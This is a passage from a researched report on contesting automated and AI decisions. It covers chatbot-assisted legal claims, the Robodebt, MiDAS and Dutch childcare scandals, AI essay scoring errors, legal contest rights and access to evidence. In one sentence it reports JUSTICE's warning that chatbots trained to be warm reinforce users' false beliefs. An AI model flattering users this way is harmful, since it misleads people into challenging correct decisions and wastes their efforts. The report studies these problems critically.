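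The catch rate can rise even when the success rate stays low. If 5% of self-represented cases succeeded both before and after the surge (an invented figure), the number of successes in a year would have grown from about 1,160 to 2,075. About 900 more people would have got a remedy, and the court would have had to deal with more than 17,000 extra cases that failed. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much harm each error does and how much work it takes to recognise a hopeless case.

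### Who gets the help, and at which stage

The legal charity JUSTICE and the Administrative Fairness Lab, a research group, surveyed 3,287 people in the UK between December 2025 and January 2026 about using chatbots for legal problems. JUSTICE's *What AI Chatbots Can Teach Us About Unmet Legal Needs* reports that 1,428 had had a legal dispute in the previous two years, and 233 of those (16.3%) had used a chatbot for help with it. Users were more often young, male and employed. Among people with a dispute, 26% of 18- to 24-year-olds had used one, compared with 10% of those aged 55 to 64. The younger group did not have more disputes, so the difference is in who gets help.

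Only 6% of chatbot users relied on a chatbot alone. Chatbot users drew on an average of 3.7 sources of help, compared with 1.9 for everyone else. They were less likely than others to consult a solicitor (33.9% against 44.6%) but somewhat more likely to contact an advice charity or helpline. The people who used chatbots seem largely to have been those already looking for help. The survey probably understates the divide, because it recruited people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and so missed anyone who is not online.

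The evidence from American filings is mixed. Cohen-Sasson found that 79% of the complaints that looked machine-written came from people who had not appeared in the sample before, compared with 70% of the others, which counts against the idea that a few habitual litigants filed them. But the share of self-represented plaintiffs with a fee waiver, which courts give to people who can't afford to file, fell from 42% to 36% after ChatGPT's release, so the poorest claimants do not seem to have gained the most.

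Tomlinson and Meers ask how AI might increase caseloads. It could tell people that their problem is a legal one, show them where to take it, or write the document. The 77 people who shared their chatbot conversations with JUSTICE had used chatbots for all three, and drafting was among the most common uses. One person contacted by a bailiff wanted a script for the phone call. Most of these uses help people with claiming when they already know that they have a problem and who it is with.

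Some chatbot use helps with naming, the step in which people recognise that they have been harmed. One participant described possible medical negligence and asked whether the chatbot agreed. Someone refused a benefit could paste in the letter and ask whether the office had applied the rules properly. But JUSTICE warns that chatbots trained to be warm are more likely to reinforce false beliefs. A chatbot that agreed with everyone would persuade people to challenge correct decisions as readily as wrong ones.

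A better-written appeal would not have got Mary Louis her apartment, because Metropolitan did not accept appeals. Nor can a chatbot help a job applicant appeal a decision they never learn about.

AI agents that act without a prompt for each step could also help before a person notices an error. Schmitz and colleagues say such agents could continuously check what a person is entitled to, though they found no sign yet of such advanced use behind the surges. An agent that compared every letter from an insurer with the policy might detect a wrong denial that the patient would have accepted. The letter would still need enough detail to check, and one patient's agent could not detect that a model was treating a whole group badly.

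### Fees, forms and word limits

Governments had responded in 56% of the cases that Schmitz and colleagues collected. In 21 cases they introduced their own AI tools, for instance to detect fake medical certificates. In 14 they made requests harder to submit. Australia considered bringing back fees for freedom of information requests, and Japanese authorities blocked some internet addresses from a public consultation. Australia's Fair Work Commission took a milder approach and began changing its forms to ask whether the applicant had used AI.

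In Ireland, people who are refused environmental information can appeal to a commissioner for €50. In April 2026 the commissioner's office stopped accepting appeals by email, so people must now appeal by post or through a web form. TheStory.ie's *Commissioner for Environmental Information stops accepting appeals through email* (2026) quotes officials discussing the change. The officials liked the form's word limit because some AI-written appeals were so long that staff might miss the point. But one noted that people could paste AI text into the form just as easily, another worried about accessibility, and a third said the office had not yet seen many such appeals. The office says the process remains accessible and disabled people can get help.

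These measures may most burden people who did nothing to cause the surge. Someone writing alone may struggle to cut a complaint to 500 words, which a chatbot can do in seconds. Web-only forms exclude people who are not online, fees exclude people with small claims or little money, and in-person appointments are hardest for people who are ill or can't miss work. Schmitz and colleagues expect such barriers to stop most surges but warn that they shut out poorer and less digitally skilled people. They prefer identity checks, which would let an office limit each person's requests, and better-designed services. Those take years to build, whereas an office that already takes payments can raise a fee almost at once.

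If an institution does nothing about a rise in complaints, people will have to wait longer, which itself makes complaining harder. Nockolds' *Employment Tribunal Backlog Continues to Grow* reports that British employment tribunals received 50,000 individual claims in 2025/26 and finished 26,000, leaving 64,000 open. At that rate, they would need almost two and a half years to clear the backlog even with no new claims. Danielle Parsons, an employment lawyer quoted by Scottish Legal News, says that the delays began long before chatbots and that some cases may not be heard until 2030 or later. A dismissed worker who needs the money now may settle for less or give up, even if her claim is good and was easy to write.

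## Automated systems that wronged thousands before they were stopped

Appeal records rarely show what an organisation does after it loses an appeal, but public inquiries can, because they question officials under oath and read their emails. Courts, auditors and inquiries have examined three large failures: Australia's Robodebt scheme, Michigan's MiDAS system for detecting unemployment fraud, and the Dutch childcare benefits scandal. In all three, a government wrongly demanded money from thousands of people and kept doing so after some of them objected.

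Robodebt and MiDAS applied fixed rules that people had written. Neither used machine learning, so their flaws should have been easier to find and explain than a flaw in a trained model.

### Robodebt

Australia pays many benefits fortnightly, and the amount depends on what the person earned that fortnight. From 2015 the Department of Human Services compared the earnings people had reported with yearly totals from the tax office. When the two differed and the department had no fortnightly figures, it often spread the yearly total evenly over the fortnights and calculated a debt from the result.

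Suppose a woman earns $2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses her job and claims benefits for the other half. Averaging her yearly total of $26,000 makes it look as if she earned $1,000 every fortnight, including the 13 in which she truthfully reported no income. The department then tells her to repay benefits she was entitled to, and she has to prove that she doesn't owe the money.

The government unlawfully claimed at least $1.763 billion from about 433,000 people in this way, according to the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021). It recovered money from about 381,000 of them, or 88%. Not all of them had accepted the debt, since the government could also withhold benefits or take the money from other income.

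Few people affected by Robodebt went to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which reviewed government decisions. In the Department of Social Services' *Questions on the Robodebt Royal Commission*, the minister Bill Shorten cites findings from the Royal Commission, a public inquiry that reported on the scheme in 2023. He mentions over 500 tribunal cases, a little more than one for every thousand people affected. The tribunal rejected income averaging in 424 cases. Shorten was attacking the previous government, and his figures leave out people who complained only to the department. Their complaints strained its complaints system in late 2016 and early 2017.

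One of the tribunal's rulings could have ended the scheme. On 8 March 2017 Terry Carney, a law professor who sat on the tribunal, ruled that a yearly total cannot prove what someone earned in a particular fortnight, and so cannot establish a debt. He ordered the department to recalculate one person's debt from fortnightly salary records, which it had the legal power to obtain. The department's lawyers found no legal error in the ruling and no grounds for appeal, according to the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023).

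Nevertheless, the department kept averaging. Carney's ruling decided a single debt and set no precedent, so other tribunal members were free to disagree. Some did, and the department used their disagreement to justify ignoring his reasoning in everyone else's case.

Hardly anyone outside the department could find out about the ruling. As a judge explains in the Federal Court of Australia's *Mechanisms in the ART Bill to Thwart Robodebt-type Maladministration*, the tribunal held these first reviews in private and did not publish its decisions. The department did not tell other tribunal members about the rulings either. A person with an identical debt would therefore have had to work out the argument alone.

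An appeal by the department would have gone to the tribunal's second tier and made the case public, as The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary* explains. In 2018 the government dropped an appeal against another ruling after one of its lawyers noted that the case would make the question of legality public. Galanter's repeat players similarly accept individual losses to protect a wider practice.

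The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, had the power to look beyond individual debts and opened an investigation in early 2017. But officials at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefits law, withheld 2014 legal advice that this use of averaging was unlawful. The Ombudsman relied on the department's assurance that the scheme was lawful, and both departments then cited the Ombudsman's report to defend the scheme.

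Two people eventually ended the scheme by going to court. Madeleine Masterton asked the Federal Court to review her debt in February 2019, and Deanna Amato did the same in June. The government tried to avoid a ruling on averaging in both cases. But Masterton's case led it to ask the Solicitor-General, one of its most senior lawyers, whether averaging was lawful, and the advice left it with no arguable defence against Amato. In November 2019, 32 months after Carney's first ruling, the government stopped raising debts solely by averaging.

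The Royal Commission called Robodebt a systemic failure on which "individual recourse to review could make no impression". That seems slightly too strong, because Masterton and Amato were also individuals challenging their own debts, though they went to court, where a ruling would have been public and much harder to ignore. The Federal Court put more of the blame on the government's response. In a passage quoted in the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Learning from merits review*, the court said the government could have avoided the hardship by heeding the tribunal or by appealing so that a court could settle the question. People had found the error by 2017, but nothing forced the department to apply that finding to anyone else.

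The department's officials knew more than came out in the original lawsuit. After evidence from the Royal Commission led to the first settlement being reopened, Beach (2026), in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*, approved a new one worth another $548.5 million on top of the earlier $112 million. The New Daily (2026) puts the scheme's total cost to the government at more than $2.4 billion.

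Australia has since made it easier for an appeal to lead to wider changes. The *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023) recommended publishing first-tier decisions that matter for other cases. The Administrative Review Tribunal replaced the old tribunal in 2024, and by December it had proposed an outside inquiry into a separate problem with how the government assigned income to benefit periods (Administrative Review Tribunal, 2024). Carney's *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission* considers the reforms a promising but untested way to deal with systemic harm.

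### MiDAS

Michigan's unemployment agency began using MiDAS, a $47 million computer system, in 2013. By mid-2015 it had flagged 53,633 cases as fraud, according to Michigan Public's *State review* (2016). In many of them, the software determined fraud with no human involvement. The state later reviewed two groups of cases. The figures for cases with some staff involvement come from the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), published about halfway through that review.

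| Who made the fraud finding | Cases reviewed | Share found wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Software alone | More than 20,000 | 93% |
| Software with some staff involvement | 14,454 | 47.5% |

Staff involvement may have prevented some errors, or staff may have handled different kinds of cases. Either way, nearly half of the findings they took part in were wrong. In 72% of those reversals, the agency had averaged someone's quarterly wages, a mistake very similar to Robodebt's. Records obtained by the Detroit Free Press also point to a fault in importing data, so MiDAS often accused people without all the information it needed, according to Government Technology's *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate*.

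People who appealed usually won. According to Michigan Public (2016), the state's Auditor General found that only 8% of the appealed fraud findings were upheld, and that the agency had never notified many of the people it accused. The 8% figure helps in working out the catch rate, but it does not show how many people appealed.

If 92% of the appealed findings were wrong, and about 93% of the rest were too, the formula from the insurance figures gives a catch rate almost equal to the appeal rate. Appeals could then have corrected half of the errors only if about half of the accused had appealed, which is hard to believe when many did not know they had been accused. The Auditor General's 8% may also cover findings in which staff took part. If the two reviews are combined, about three-quarters of all the findings were wrong, and the catch rate could have been up to a quarter higher than the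 appeal rate. If one in ten of the accused had appealed, appeals would have caught about 12% of the errors.

The reversal rate was a good estimate of the error rate for MiDAS, but the Inspector General's sample of denials showed that it was a very poor one for Medicare Advantage.

People who won an appeal could still be told they owed money. Blanche Jackson successfully appealed a finding of fraud, but the state still said she owed $4,000.

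It is hard to say exactly what ended the automated findings. In August 2015 Steve Gray, a law professor who ran a nonprofit for unemployed workers, criticised the system in an interview with Michigan Public (2015). The agency stopped making fraud findings by software alone that month, though this doesn't show that public criticism was the reason. The Auditor General's reports came out in 2016, and a member of Congress, Sander Levin, pressed the state to review all the cases. Gray's organisation helped people with their claims, so individual complaints probably contributed by reaching someone who saw many of them. Those affected waited nearly nine years for a settlement, according to the University of Michigan (2024).

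### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

Dutch parents can receive an allowance for childcare. Between 2004 and 2019 the tax office wrongly accused tens of thousands of them of fraud and ordered them to repay everything they had received, sometimes over very small mistakes, according to DutchNews' *Childcare benefit report slams failings which ruined lives* (2024). Social workers removed more than 1,600 children of affected parents from their homes.

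*Unprecedented injustice* (Dutch House of Representatives, 2020), a parliamentary committee's report on the scandal, criticised an "all or nothing" approach, under which one error could cost a family the whole allowance. The tax office also investigated parents in groups, accepting the risk of pursuing people who had done nothing wrong. Parents it accused of malice or gross negligence could not repay in instalments.

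The role of software was less clear here than in Australia or Michigan. The tax office used risk profiles that included nationality to select people for checks, but the committee left these profiles to a separate investigation by the data protection authority. The committee's findings are mainly about a harsh rule and the officials, ministers and judges who applied it on a large scale.

Until October 2019 the administrative courts sided with the government against parents who challenged the all-or-nothing rule, which the tribunal in Australia mostly did not do. The committee found that the courts had applied the law more harshly than it required. The catch rate's P(correction | claiming) term was therefore close to zero for anyone who objected to the rule itself. The committee investigated what ministers knew rather than how many parents appealed, but even a very high appeal rate would have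 corrected few of these errors.

Failed appeals may even have helped to keep the rule going, because a court that upholds a bad rule gives officials a reason to ignore the next complaint. One of the explanations the committee heard for the long delay was that the courts had upheld the practice.

In August 2013 officials at the Ministry of Social Affairs also warned that full repayment was a harsh penalty for parents who had not understood the rules. In August 2017 the National Ombudsman criticised the treatment of several hundred families, but the government regarded this as an isolated case it had already dealt with. The Council of State, the highest administrative court, abandoned the all-or-nothing approach in October 2019. In March 2020 official reports found that the problems went far beyond the families in the Ombudsman's report.

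The number of victims is still in dispute. About 44,000 people have received compensation, usually of €30,000 or more. In June 2026 the newspaper NRC reported that at least 20,000 of them had not been victims, according to NL Times' *Some 20,000 parents wrongly compensated as victims of benefits scandal, sources say* (2026). The government had treated parents as victims if the tax office stopped their allowance without sending a letter that gave them a chance to respond. Records showed that many had received such a letter, but the government chose to believe parents who said they had not. The ministry did not deny the report, but said it could not give a number without reassessing every file.

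If NRC's sources are right, the government mistakenly paid out at least €600 million while trying to make up for earlier errors. Officials' internal warnings and a government audit revealed the mistake.

### Why more appeals would not have been enough

| | Robodebt | MiDAS | Dutch childcare benefits |
|---|---|---|---|
| People wronged | About 433,000 | At least 20,000 | Disputed (44,000 compensated) |
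| Number who challenged | Over 500 tribunal cases | Unclear | Unclear |
| Usual result | The person won | The person won | The person lost, if objecting to the rule |
| What came before the end | Two court cases | Public criticism | An Ombudsman's report, then new court rulings |

Better notices and help with appeals might have helped a lot in Michigan, where many people never learned they had been accused and those who appealed usually won. In Australia, doubling the number of tribunal cases would have cancelled or reduced several hundred more debts, but the department had already lost hundreds of cases and carried on. In the Netherlands, more appeals against the rule would mostly have failed.

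However, these cases can't show how often appeals fail to stop a flawed system. Parliaments and courts investigate disasters, but when an agency corrects a fault after the first few complaints, there is usually no inquiry and perhaps no public record. Suppose 100 agencies run flawed systems and 90 of them fix the flaw after early appeals. Investigators would study only the other ten and find that appeals had failed in every one.

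Hindsight also makes the warnings look clearer than they were. Carney's ruling stands out now, but in 2017 other members of the same tribunal were still reaching different conclusions. All three systems belonged to governments, which courts and legislators could force to hand over documents. A similar failure at a private company might never receive this much scrutiny.

The cases show that successful appeals don't necessarily stop a system quickly, even when it has wronged huge numbers of people. Robodebt, for example, lost 424 appeals.

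### A teacher in Massachusetts

Some errors that people caught early left a public record. In 2025 Massachusetts used AI to score essays in its annual school tests, the MCAS. In mid-July, an elementary school teacher in Lowell compared students' essays with their scores and noticed that they did not match. The district's assistant superintendent looked at three of the essays and found one score off by one point and another off by two. The third essay had received zero out of seven, and she thought it deserved six.

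The state releases preliminary scores to school districts and gives them time each year to report problems. The Lowell district reported three essays, and the testing contractor, Cognia, investigated and rescored the affected essays by early August. *More than 1,000 MCAS essays scored incorrectly due to AI mishap* gives the total as about 1,400 essays out of 750,000, in 145 districts. Lowell's three essays were about 0.2% of the errors, but reporting them led to the correction of all the others that the investigation found.

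That is a much better result than 424 tribunal rulings achieved in Australia. The state had a reason to publish accurate scores and could correct them without giving up money or a policy. It also described the fault as a temporary technical issue, which is easier to admit and repair than a flaw in how the model judges writing. If the model regularly undervalued a certain style of essay, a teacher might attribute a low score to a difference of opinion.

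The teacher who noticed was well placed to do so, because teachers can read the essay beside the score, know how to mark, and see the work of many students. A child who receives a zero may believe it. Teachers have less reason to query a score that is too high, but Cognia also rechecked random batches of essays.

People were already checking some of the scores. Kang, in *An open letter about AI grading children's essays*, a blog post opposing the practice, writes that humans looked at only 10% of the essays. If that 10% was a fair sample, they would have come across about 140 of the faulty scores. Either the fault arose after they had read the essays, or nobody recognised it from their checks before the teacher did.

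School districts can also challenge scores in bulk. Over two years, the Dallas district challenged thousands of AI-generated essay scores on Texas's state tests, according to Government Technology. A district has staff who can compare scores across schools, and it does not need each family to notice a mistake.

### Students in England

Protest worked even faster in England in 2020. Students could not sit their final school exams because of COVID-19, so the exam regulator, Ofqual, used an algorithm to set their grades. Students protested, and critics warned that the grades discriminated by social background. Within days of the first results, the government replaced the algorithm's grades with teachers' assessments.

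The complaints succeeded, but not through review on request. One of the main criticisms, according to Pursuit's *What is the law when AI makes the ‘decisions’?* (2021), was that students had no process for appealing their grades. If they could have appealed individually, the government might have found it easier to defend the algorithm and correct only the worst results.

The circumstances also made it unusually easy for students to recognise a problem and know whom to blame. They received their grades at the same time and could compare them with their classmates' results and their teachers' expectations, whereas Mary Louis had only her own score to go on. Everyone knew that an algorithm had been involved and which public body was responsible for it. University places were at stake, so students had a strong reason to act at once.

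The protests did not show how many grades were wrong, and teachers may have graded too generously. But the change also applied to students who had never complained, whereas the tribunal's rulings on Robodebt did not extend to people who had not appealed.

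## What legal rights to contest AI decisions provide

The students in England already had a legal right to contest automated decisions under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's data protection law, which still applied in Britain in 2020. But the right covers only decisions that software makes on its own, and Ofqual said that teachers and exam board officials had taken part in setting the grades.

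Legislators have since created more such rights, which help at different stages. In the table, "unasked" means that an organisation must act for everyone affected, and "on request" means that it must act only for people who ask.

| Law | Being told | Reasons | Evidence | Human review | Correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22(3) and related rights | Unasked | On request | On request: own data | On request | On request: wrong data |
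| UK Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 | Unasked | On request | On request: own data | On request | On request: wrong data |
| EU AI Act, Articles 26 and 86 | Unasked | On request | None | None | None |
| EU Digital Services Act, Articles 17, 20 and 21 | Unasked | Unasked | None | On request | If a complaint succeeds |
| EU Platform Work Directive | Unasked | Unasked for lost pay or a closed account, otherwise on request | On request: own data | On request | If the decision broke the worker's rights |
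| California rules | Unasked | On request | On request: output and parameters | On request, with exceptions | On request: wrong data, under a separate right |
| Colorado Senate Bill 26-189 | Unasked | Unasked: the software's role | On request: own data and its sources | On request, if "commercially reasonable" | On request: wrong data, but not scores |

Wherever these laws provide for human review of a decision, the affected person has to request it. The Platform Work Directive, which covers people who find work through apps, comes closest to an exception. It requires a human to make any decision to suspend or close a worker's account, but the worker still has to request a review of that decision.

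### Learning about the decision

These laws help most with the first step, learning that there was a decision. Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189* covers jobs, housing, education, lending, insurance, health care and essential public services. If software materially influences a decision against someone, the organisation has 30 days to describe the decision and the software's role in plain language. It must also explain the person's rights. Ranking applicants counts as influence if it affects the outcome, so job applicants should at least be told when software keeps a recruiter from seeing them.

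The Digital Services Act similarly requires social media platforms to give users reasons for restricting a post, even if they only show it to fewer people.

Other notices are easier to miss. Zweifel-Keegan (2026) explains in *A view from DC* that California's notice comes when or before a business collects the personal information, which may be well before any decision. Colorado also requires a notice before a decision, but a prominent public posting is enough.

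In the invented example at the start, the catch rate would rise from 3.8% to 6.3% if everyone learned of the decision, and to 9% if reviewers also corrected every wrong decision that reached them.

### Who can use the rights

The GDPR's right to contest applies only when software alone made the decision. The EU's highest court interpreted "decision" broadly in a 2023 case about SCHUFA, a German credit-scoring company. It held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it. Under the UK Act, a decision counts as solely automated if no human was meaningfully involved.

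California's test is whether a human knew how to interpret the software's output, analysed it along with other relevant information, and had the authority to change the decision. Cigna's doctors, who spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each denial, would probably fail that test, but the state's rules do not cover insurance decisions.

California also makes an exception for software that solely assesses a person's ability to perform in a hiring or admission decision. A business that uses it need not offer an opt-out or a human appeal if the software works for that purpose and does not unlawfully discriminate. But a rejected applicant might want to dispute whether the software meets those two conditions.

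Colorado's law applies even when a human makes the final decision, but it excludes content moderation and some fraud-prevention technology. A fraud-detection system like MiDAS might therefore fall outside it, depending on how courts read the exclusion.

The Colorado law would help someone like Mary Louis in some ways. Her landlord would have to consider an appeal if review was commercially reasonable. The reviewer would need the authority to overrule the software, would have to consider relevant evidence, and could not default to the score. But the landlord would not have to correct the score. If the landlord ignored her request, she would have to rely on the state's attorney general, because the law gives individuals no new right to sue. Until 2030, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026), the attorney general must usually give an organisation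 60 days to fix a violation before taking it to court.

### What applies in December 2026

The GDPR and the Digital Services Act are in force, and the UK Act's rules on automated decisions have applied since February 2026. EU governments had until 2 December to write the Platform Work Directive into national law. A courier with a claim against a private company would normally have to rely on that national law.

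Most of the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, were due to apply in August 2026. An amending regulation took effect on 27 July, according to Digital Policy Alert, a database of technology laws. It delayed these rules until 2 December 2027, according to iubenda's *Parliament adopts the AI Omnibus*. The delay covers the duty to tell people that they are subject to such a system. Article 86, which gives people a right to an explanation, is in a different chapter, but it applies only to high-risk systems, so it is doubtful whether people can use it before December 2027.

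The GDPR may change too. EU governments settled their position on proposed amendments in October 2026, but they still had to negotiate with the European Parliament, according to White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*.

The California and Colorado rules begin on 1 January 2027. A lawsuit by the AI company xAI could delay Colorado's, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, written for the US Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026) says that the attorney general has promised to focus enforcement on "egregious and intentional violations", but objects that the promise is not binding and that businesses cannot rely on it when planning. Affected people have the opposite worry, that an organisation that carelessly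 ignores requests for review might face no penalty at first.

### Reasons and evidence

A lender might tell a rejected applicant that her debts are too high for her income. She can understand that reason and still be unable to show that the decision was wrong, because she may not know which debts the lender counted, whether it calculated the ratio correctly, or whether people with similar debts got loans.

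Explanations of machine-learning models have the same limitation, as Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026) show in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*. Suppose an explanation reveals that asking for a larger loan would have improved the applicant's chances. This odd result may mean that the model is wrong about some applicants like her, but the model could still be right about her. Most models make some mistakes, so finding one about similar applicants is not enough to overturn a particular decision.

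A common type of explanation, called counterfactual, describes what would have changed the result, such as an income $5,000 higher. This helps someone planning to apply again, but it takes the decision as given. Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, define contestability as having enough information to demand that an organisation revoke its decision. They find counterfactual explanations an inefficient way to detect errors in the data or the computation.

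*Designing for Contestation* (Lyons, Velloso and Miller, 2019) describes the statement of reasons that people have long been able to request from the Australian government under public law. The statement should set out the reasons for the decision, the important findings of fact and the evidence for those findings.

### What 168 legal cases show

*Beyond Explanation* (Stewart, 2026) surveys 168 legal and regulatory cases about algorithms, from 19 countries between 2012 and 2025, to examine whether people who obtain evidence are more likely to succeed. Success meant a judgment, a court order, a regulator's finding against the organisation, or a settlement of at least $50,000.

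| Access to evidence | Succeeded | Failed | Still open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full: the data, the results, and the system's logic or comparable cases | 45 | 6 | 1 |
| Partial: the results, or a pattern visible in them | 56 | 2 | 30 |
| None | 1 | 10 | 17 |

Among resolved cases, 101 of 109 with some access to evidence succeeded (93%), compared with 1 of 11 without it (9%). The one success without access was against California's unemployment agency, which had locked large numbers of people out of the system and gave way after public and political pressure. All six failures with full access were cases against online platforms, which an American law shields from liability for what their users post.

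Stewart warns that the difference almost certainly reflects selection effects. Lawyers turn down cases they cannot prove, and people who obtain the evidence and find nothing wrong may drop their cases. People with strong cases may also be more likely both to get the evidence and to win. Government agencies and well-funded public interest groups brought 85 of the 120 resolved cases and had evidence in all 85, so the people without evidence also had fewer resources.

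The way Stewart classified the cases may have widened the gap. In doubtful cases, Stewart counted people as having partial access if they could make a specific, testable claim about the system, and as having none if their claims remained general. Specific claims are more likely to succeed regardless of access. Stewart also coded all the cases alone. When Stewart recoded 50 of them two weeks later, 47 received the same access rating, which shows consistency but not that another researcher would have agreed.

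The group without evidence is also very small. The 95% confidence interval for its success rate is 0.2% to 41%, still far below 93%, but just 11 of its 28 cases have been resolved. If all 17 open cases succeeded, the rate would be 64%. Another part of the paper lists 13 resolved cases for this group.

Stewart also compared cases by the quality of the explanation people had received. People with evidence won 92–94% of the time, whether the explanation was detailed, partial or missing. Four cases had a detailed explanation but no evidence, and all four failed. This fits the argument that explanations are not enough, but four cases are too few to establish it.

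Sometimes the lack of evidence is itself grounds for a challenge. The Houston school district used a statistical system to evaluate teachers and ended some of their contracts based on its scores. The company that designed the system treated its methods as trade secrets. Lyons and colleagues describe how twelve teachers and their union successfully argued in court that this secrecy left teachers unable to challenge the decisions meaningfully, in violation of their constitutional rights.

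### What would make a decision contestable

Freiesleben and colleagues identify three kinds of evidence that, by an organisation's own standards, should persuade it to reverse a decision. One is proof that it used wrong data and that the correct data would have changed the result. To show this, people would need to see the data used about them and try other values in the model.

Another is relevant information that the model left out, such as Louis's references. If a model makes the best possible use of its information, adding more cannot increase its expected number of wrong decisions. But a model cannot process information it was not built to use, so Louis would have had to persuade a person that her references outweighed the score.

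The third kind is disagreement between equally good models. A lender that trains a model several times on the same data, with small arbitrary differences in the settings, can get models that are about equally accurate but disagree about particular applicants. If the applicant's data are correct, then for a model chosen at random:

P(wrong about the applicant) ≥ min(share of models that approve, share that reject)

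Suppose 60 of 100 models reject an applicant and 40 approve her. If she should have been approved, 60 models are wrong; otherwise, 40 are. A model chosen at random therefore has at least a 40% chance of being wrong about her. But this does not mean that her rejection has a 40% chance of being wrong, because the mistaken models may be the ones that approved her.

Such disagreement is a good reason for a person to look at the case, and a lender could check for it without waiting for a complaint. But this check would miss many systematic errors, because all 100 models could make the same mistake if they learned from the same flawed data.

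Stewart proposes letting people test the system that made the decision, using up to 50 altered versions of their own case. In an invented example, an employer's software scores Maria, who is 58, at 0.42, below the 0.60 she needs. When she changes her graduation year from 1991 to 2011, the score rises to 0.71. The employer would have to justify the difference, though it would not have to hire her. Huang and Grote also suggest giving people a limited number of tests.

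This would give people something to use in an appeal without hiring a lawyer or seeing the model's code. Ready-made tests for characteristics such as age could help someone who had no idea what had gone wrong. But Maria would still have to doubt the rejection enough to start testing. An employer could also program the test version to behave better than the real one, so Stewart wants regulators to make unannounced checks.

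It is debatable whether Europeans already have a right to such evidence. Freiesleben and colleagues argue that the GDPR can support such a right, because it lets people express their point of view and because the right to an explanation need not be limited to today's standard methods. Stewart thinks the GDPR could be read this way but in practice gives people only explanations. In 2021, the American law professors Margot Kaminski and Jennifer Urban called the GDPR's right to contest "barely articulated".

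### Why a right can matter even if few people use it

In *The Right to Contest AI* (2021), Kaminski and Urban argue for a right modelled on due process, the principle that the state must treat people fairly before it takes away something important. They want this right in addition to rules for whole systems. Due process has always had purposes besides accuracy. A hearing can prevent mistakes, but it also recognises that a person is entitled to answer when others decide about her life.

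In a related argument, Huang and Grote say that opaque decisions about jobs and loans weaken people's agency, their ability to direct their own lives, and that being able to contest those decisions restores some of it. This is a reason to let people take part in a decision even when doing so does not change the result. Article 22(3) of the GDPR accordingly lists the right to express a point of view separately from the right to contest the decision.

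Stewart also argues for access to evidence on grounds of fairness. A challenge should be decided on the evidence, and a procedure that rejects people because they could not obtain that evidence is hard to regard as legitimate, even if better access would not help many of them win.

On this view, the right to contest a decision can be effective even if few people appeal, just as the right to a fair trial protects most people even though they never stand trial. The job seekers surveyed by Wang and colleagues may have reasoned this way, since they valued human re-review about equally at every error rate.

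According to Huang and Grote, some critics object that legal rights to contest AI decisions hold software to a higher standard than human institutions, which often cannot fully explain their decisions either. Stewart replies that lawyers can question a human decision-maker but not software. Software can also repeat the same test exactly, which makes it easier to examine than a person's judgement.

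A formal right is also not enough to satisfy the argument from dignity. A reviewer who approves the software's answer without reading a person's case shows her little respect. Someone who doesn't appeal because she does not know about the right, or is afraid to use it, has not freely chosen to stay silent. Having to appeal can itself be an indignity, as it was for people who had to prove that they did not owe a Robodebt.

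These arguments do not make individual complaints a good way to check whether a system is accurate. Huang and Grote point out that a person who contests a decision has to find the error themselves, whereas a model's developers and the organisations that use it are responsible for showing that it is reliable. Lyons and colleagues suggest using audits to find discrimination built into an algorithm.

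## Checks that do not wait for a complaint

The argument for audits predates the software. *The New Due Process* (Marcus, Engstrom and Setzer, 2026) describes a 1965 study of several hundred Americans whose welfare claims had failed. Only two knew enough about the hearing process to use it. In 1970, the US Supreme Court still relied on notices and hearings to make welfare decisions accurate in *Goldberg v. Kelly*.

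Jerry Mashaw, a law professor who studied agencies that decide huge numbers of claims, thought agencies could not rely on appeals to catch their errors. He wrote in 1974 that hearings and appeals suit people who are assertive, understand the programme's rules and can gather evidence and argue from it, and that few people on welfare fitted that description. He wanted agencies to set standards for accuracy, regularly check decisions against them, and respond to the results with training or extra staff. Finding errors would then be the agency's job rather than the claimant's. Marcus and colleagues want American courts to do something similar for debt and eviction cases, where most defendants have no lawyer.

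Mashaw (1980) also asked how much accuracy is worth. He reported in *How Much of What Quality?* that a disability award was worth about $30,000 on average and that the Social Security Administration spent less than $500 deciding each claim. On those figures, avoiding one more error in every hundred claims would justify spending 60% more on all of them. He did not trust this sum, because a wrong refusal leaves the $30,000 with taxpayers instead of a disabled person, so the money isn't lost. Refusing someone who is severely disabled also does far more harm than misjudging a borderline case, where reviewers may not even agree on the right answer. He could therefore see some sense in looking only for clear errors.

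Richard Greenberg, a judge who heard Social Security appeals, called Mashaw's later book on the subject "a paean to the unleashed bureaucracy". In his review, *Mashaw, Bureaucratic Justice* (1984), he objected that its approach would give managers more power over the judges who check them. By then, judges were granting more than half of the claims they heard, so appeals were no longer a minor part of the system, and published rulings could also affect people who never appealed. Robodebt's tribunal rulings, which were unpublished and ignored, suggest that he had a point. But Greenberg also reported that individual judges' reversal rates ranged from 10% to 90%, so the result of an appeal must have depended heavily on which judge heard it.

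### Quality review for veterans

The Board of Veterans' Appeals, which decides American veterans' disputes over disability pay and other benefits, tried something close to Mashaw's idea. For nearly 15 years its staff attorneys read a random 5–10% of judges' draft decisions. When they found a legal error, they wrote to the judge, who could correct it before the board issued the decision.

The attorneys read a random selection of drafts, so researchers could compare those drafts with the rest. Ho, Handan-Nader and colleagues (2019), in *Quality review of mass adjudication*, examined nearly 600,000 cases and found that the review had no appreciable effect on how often veterans appealed or how often the decisions were overturned. If judges wrote every draft more carefully because any of them might be selected, both groups would have improved equally and the comparison would miss that benefit.

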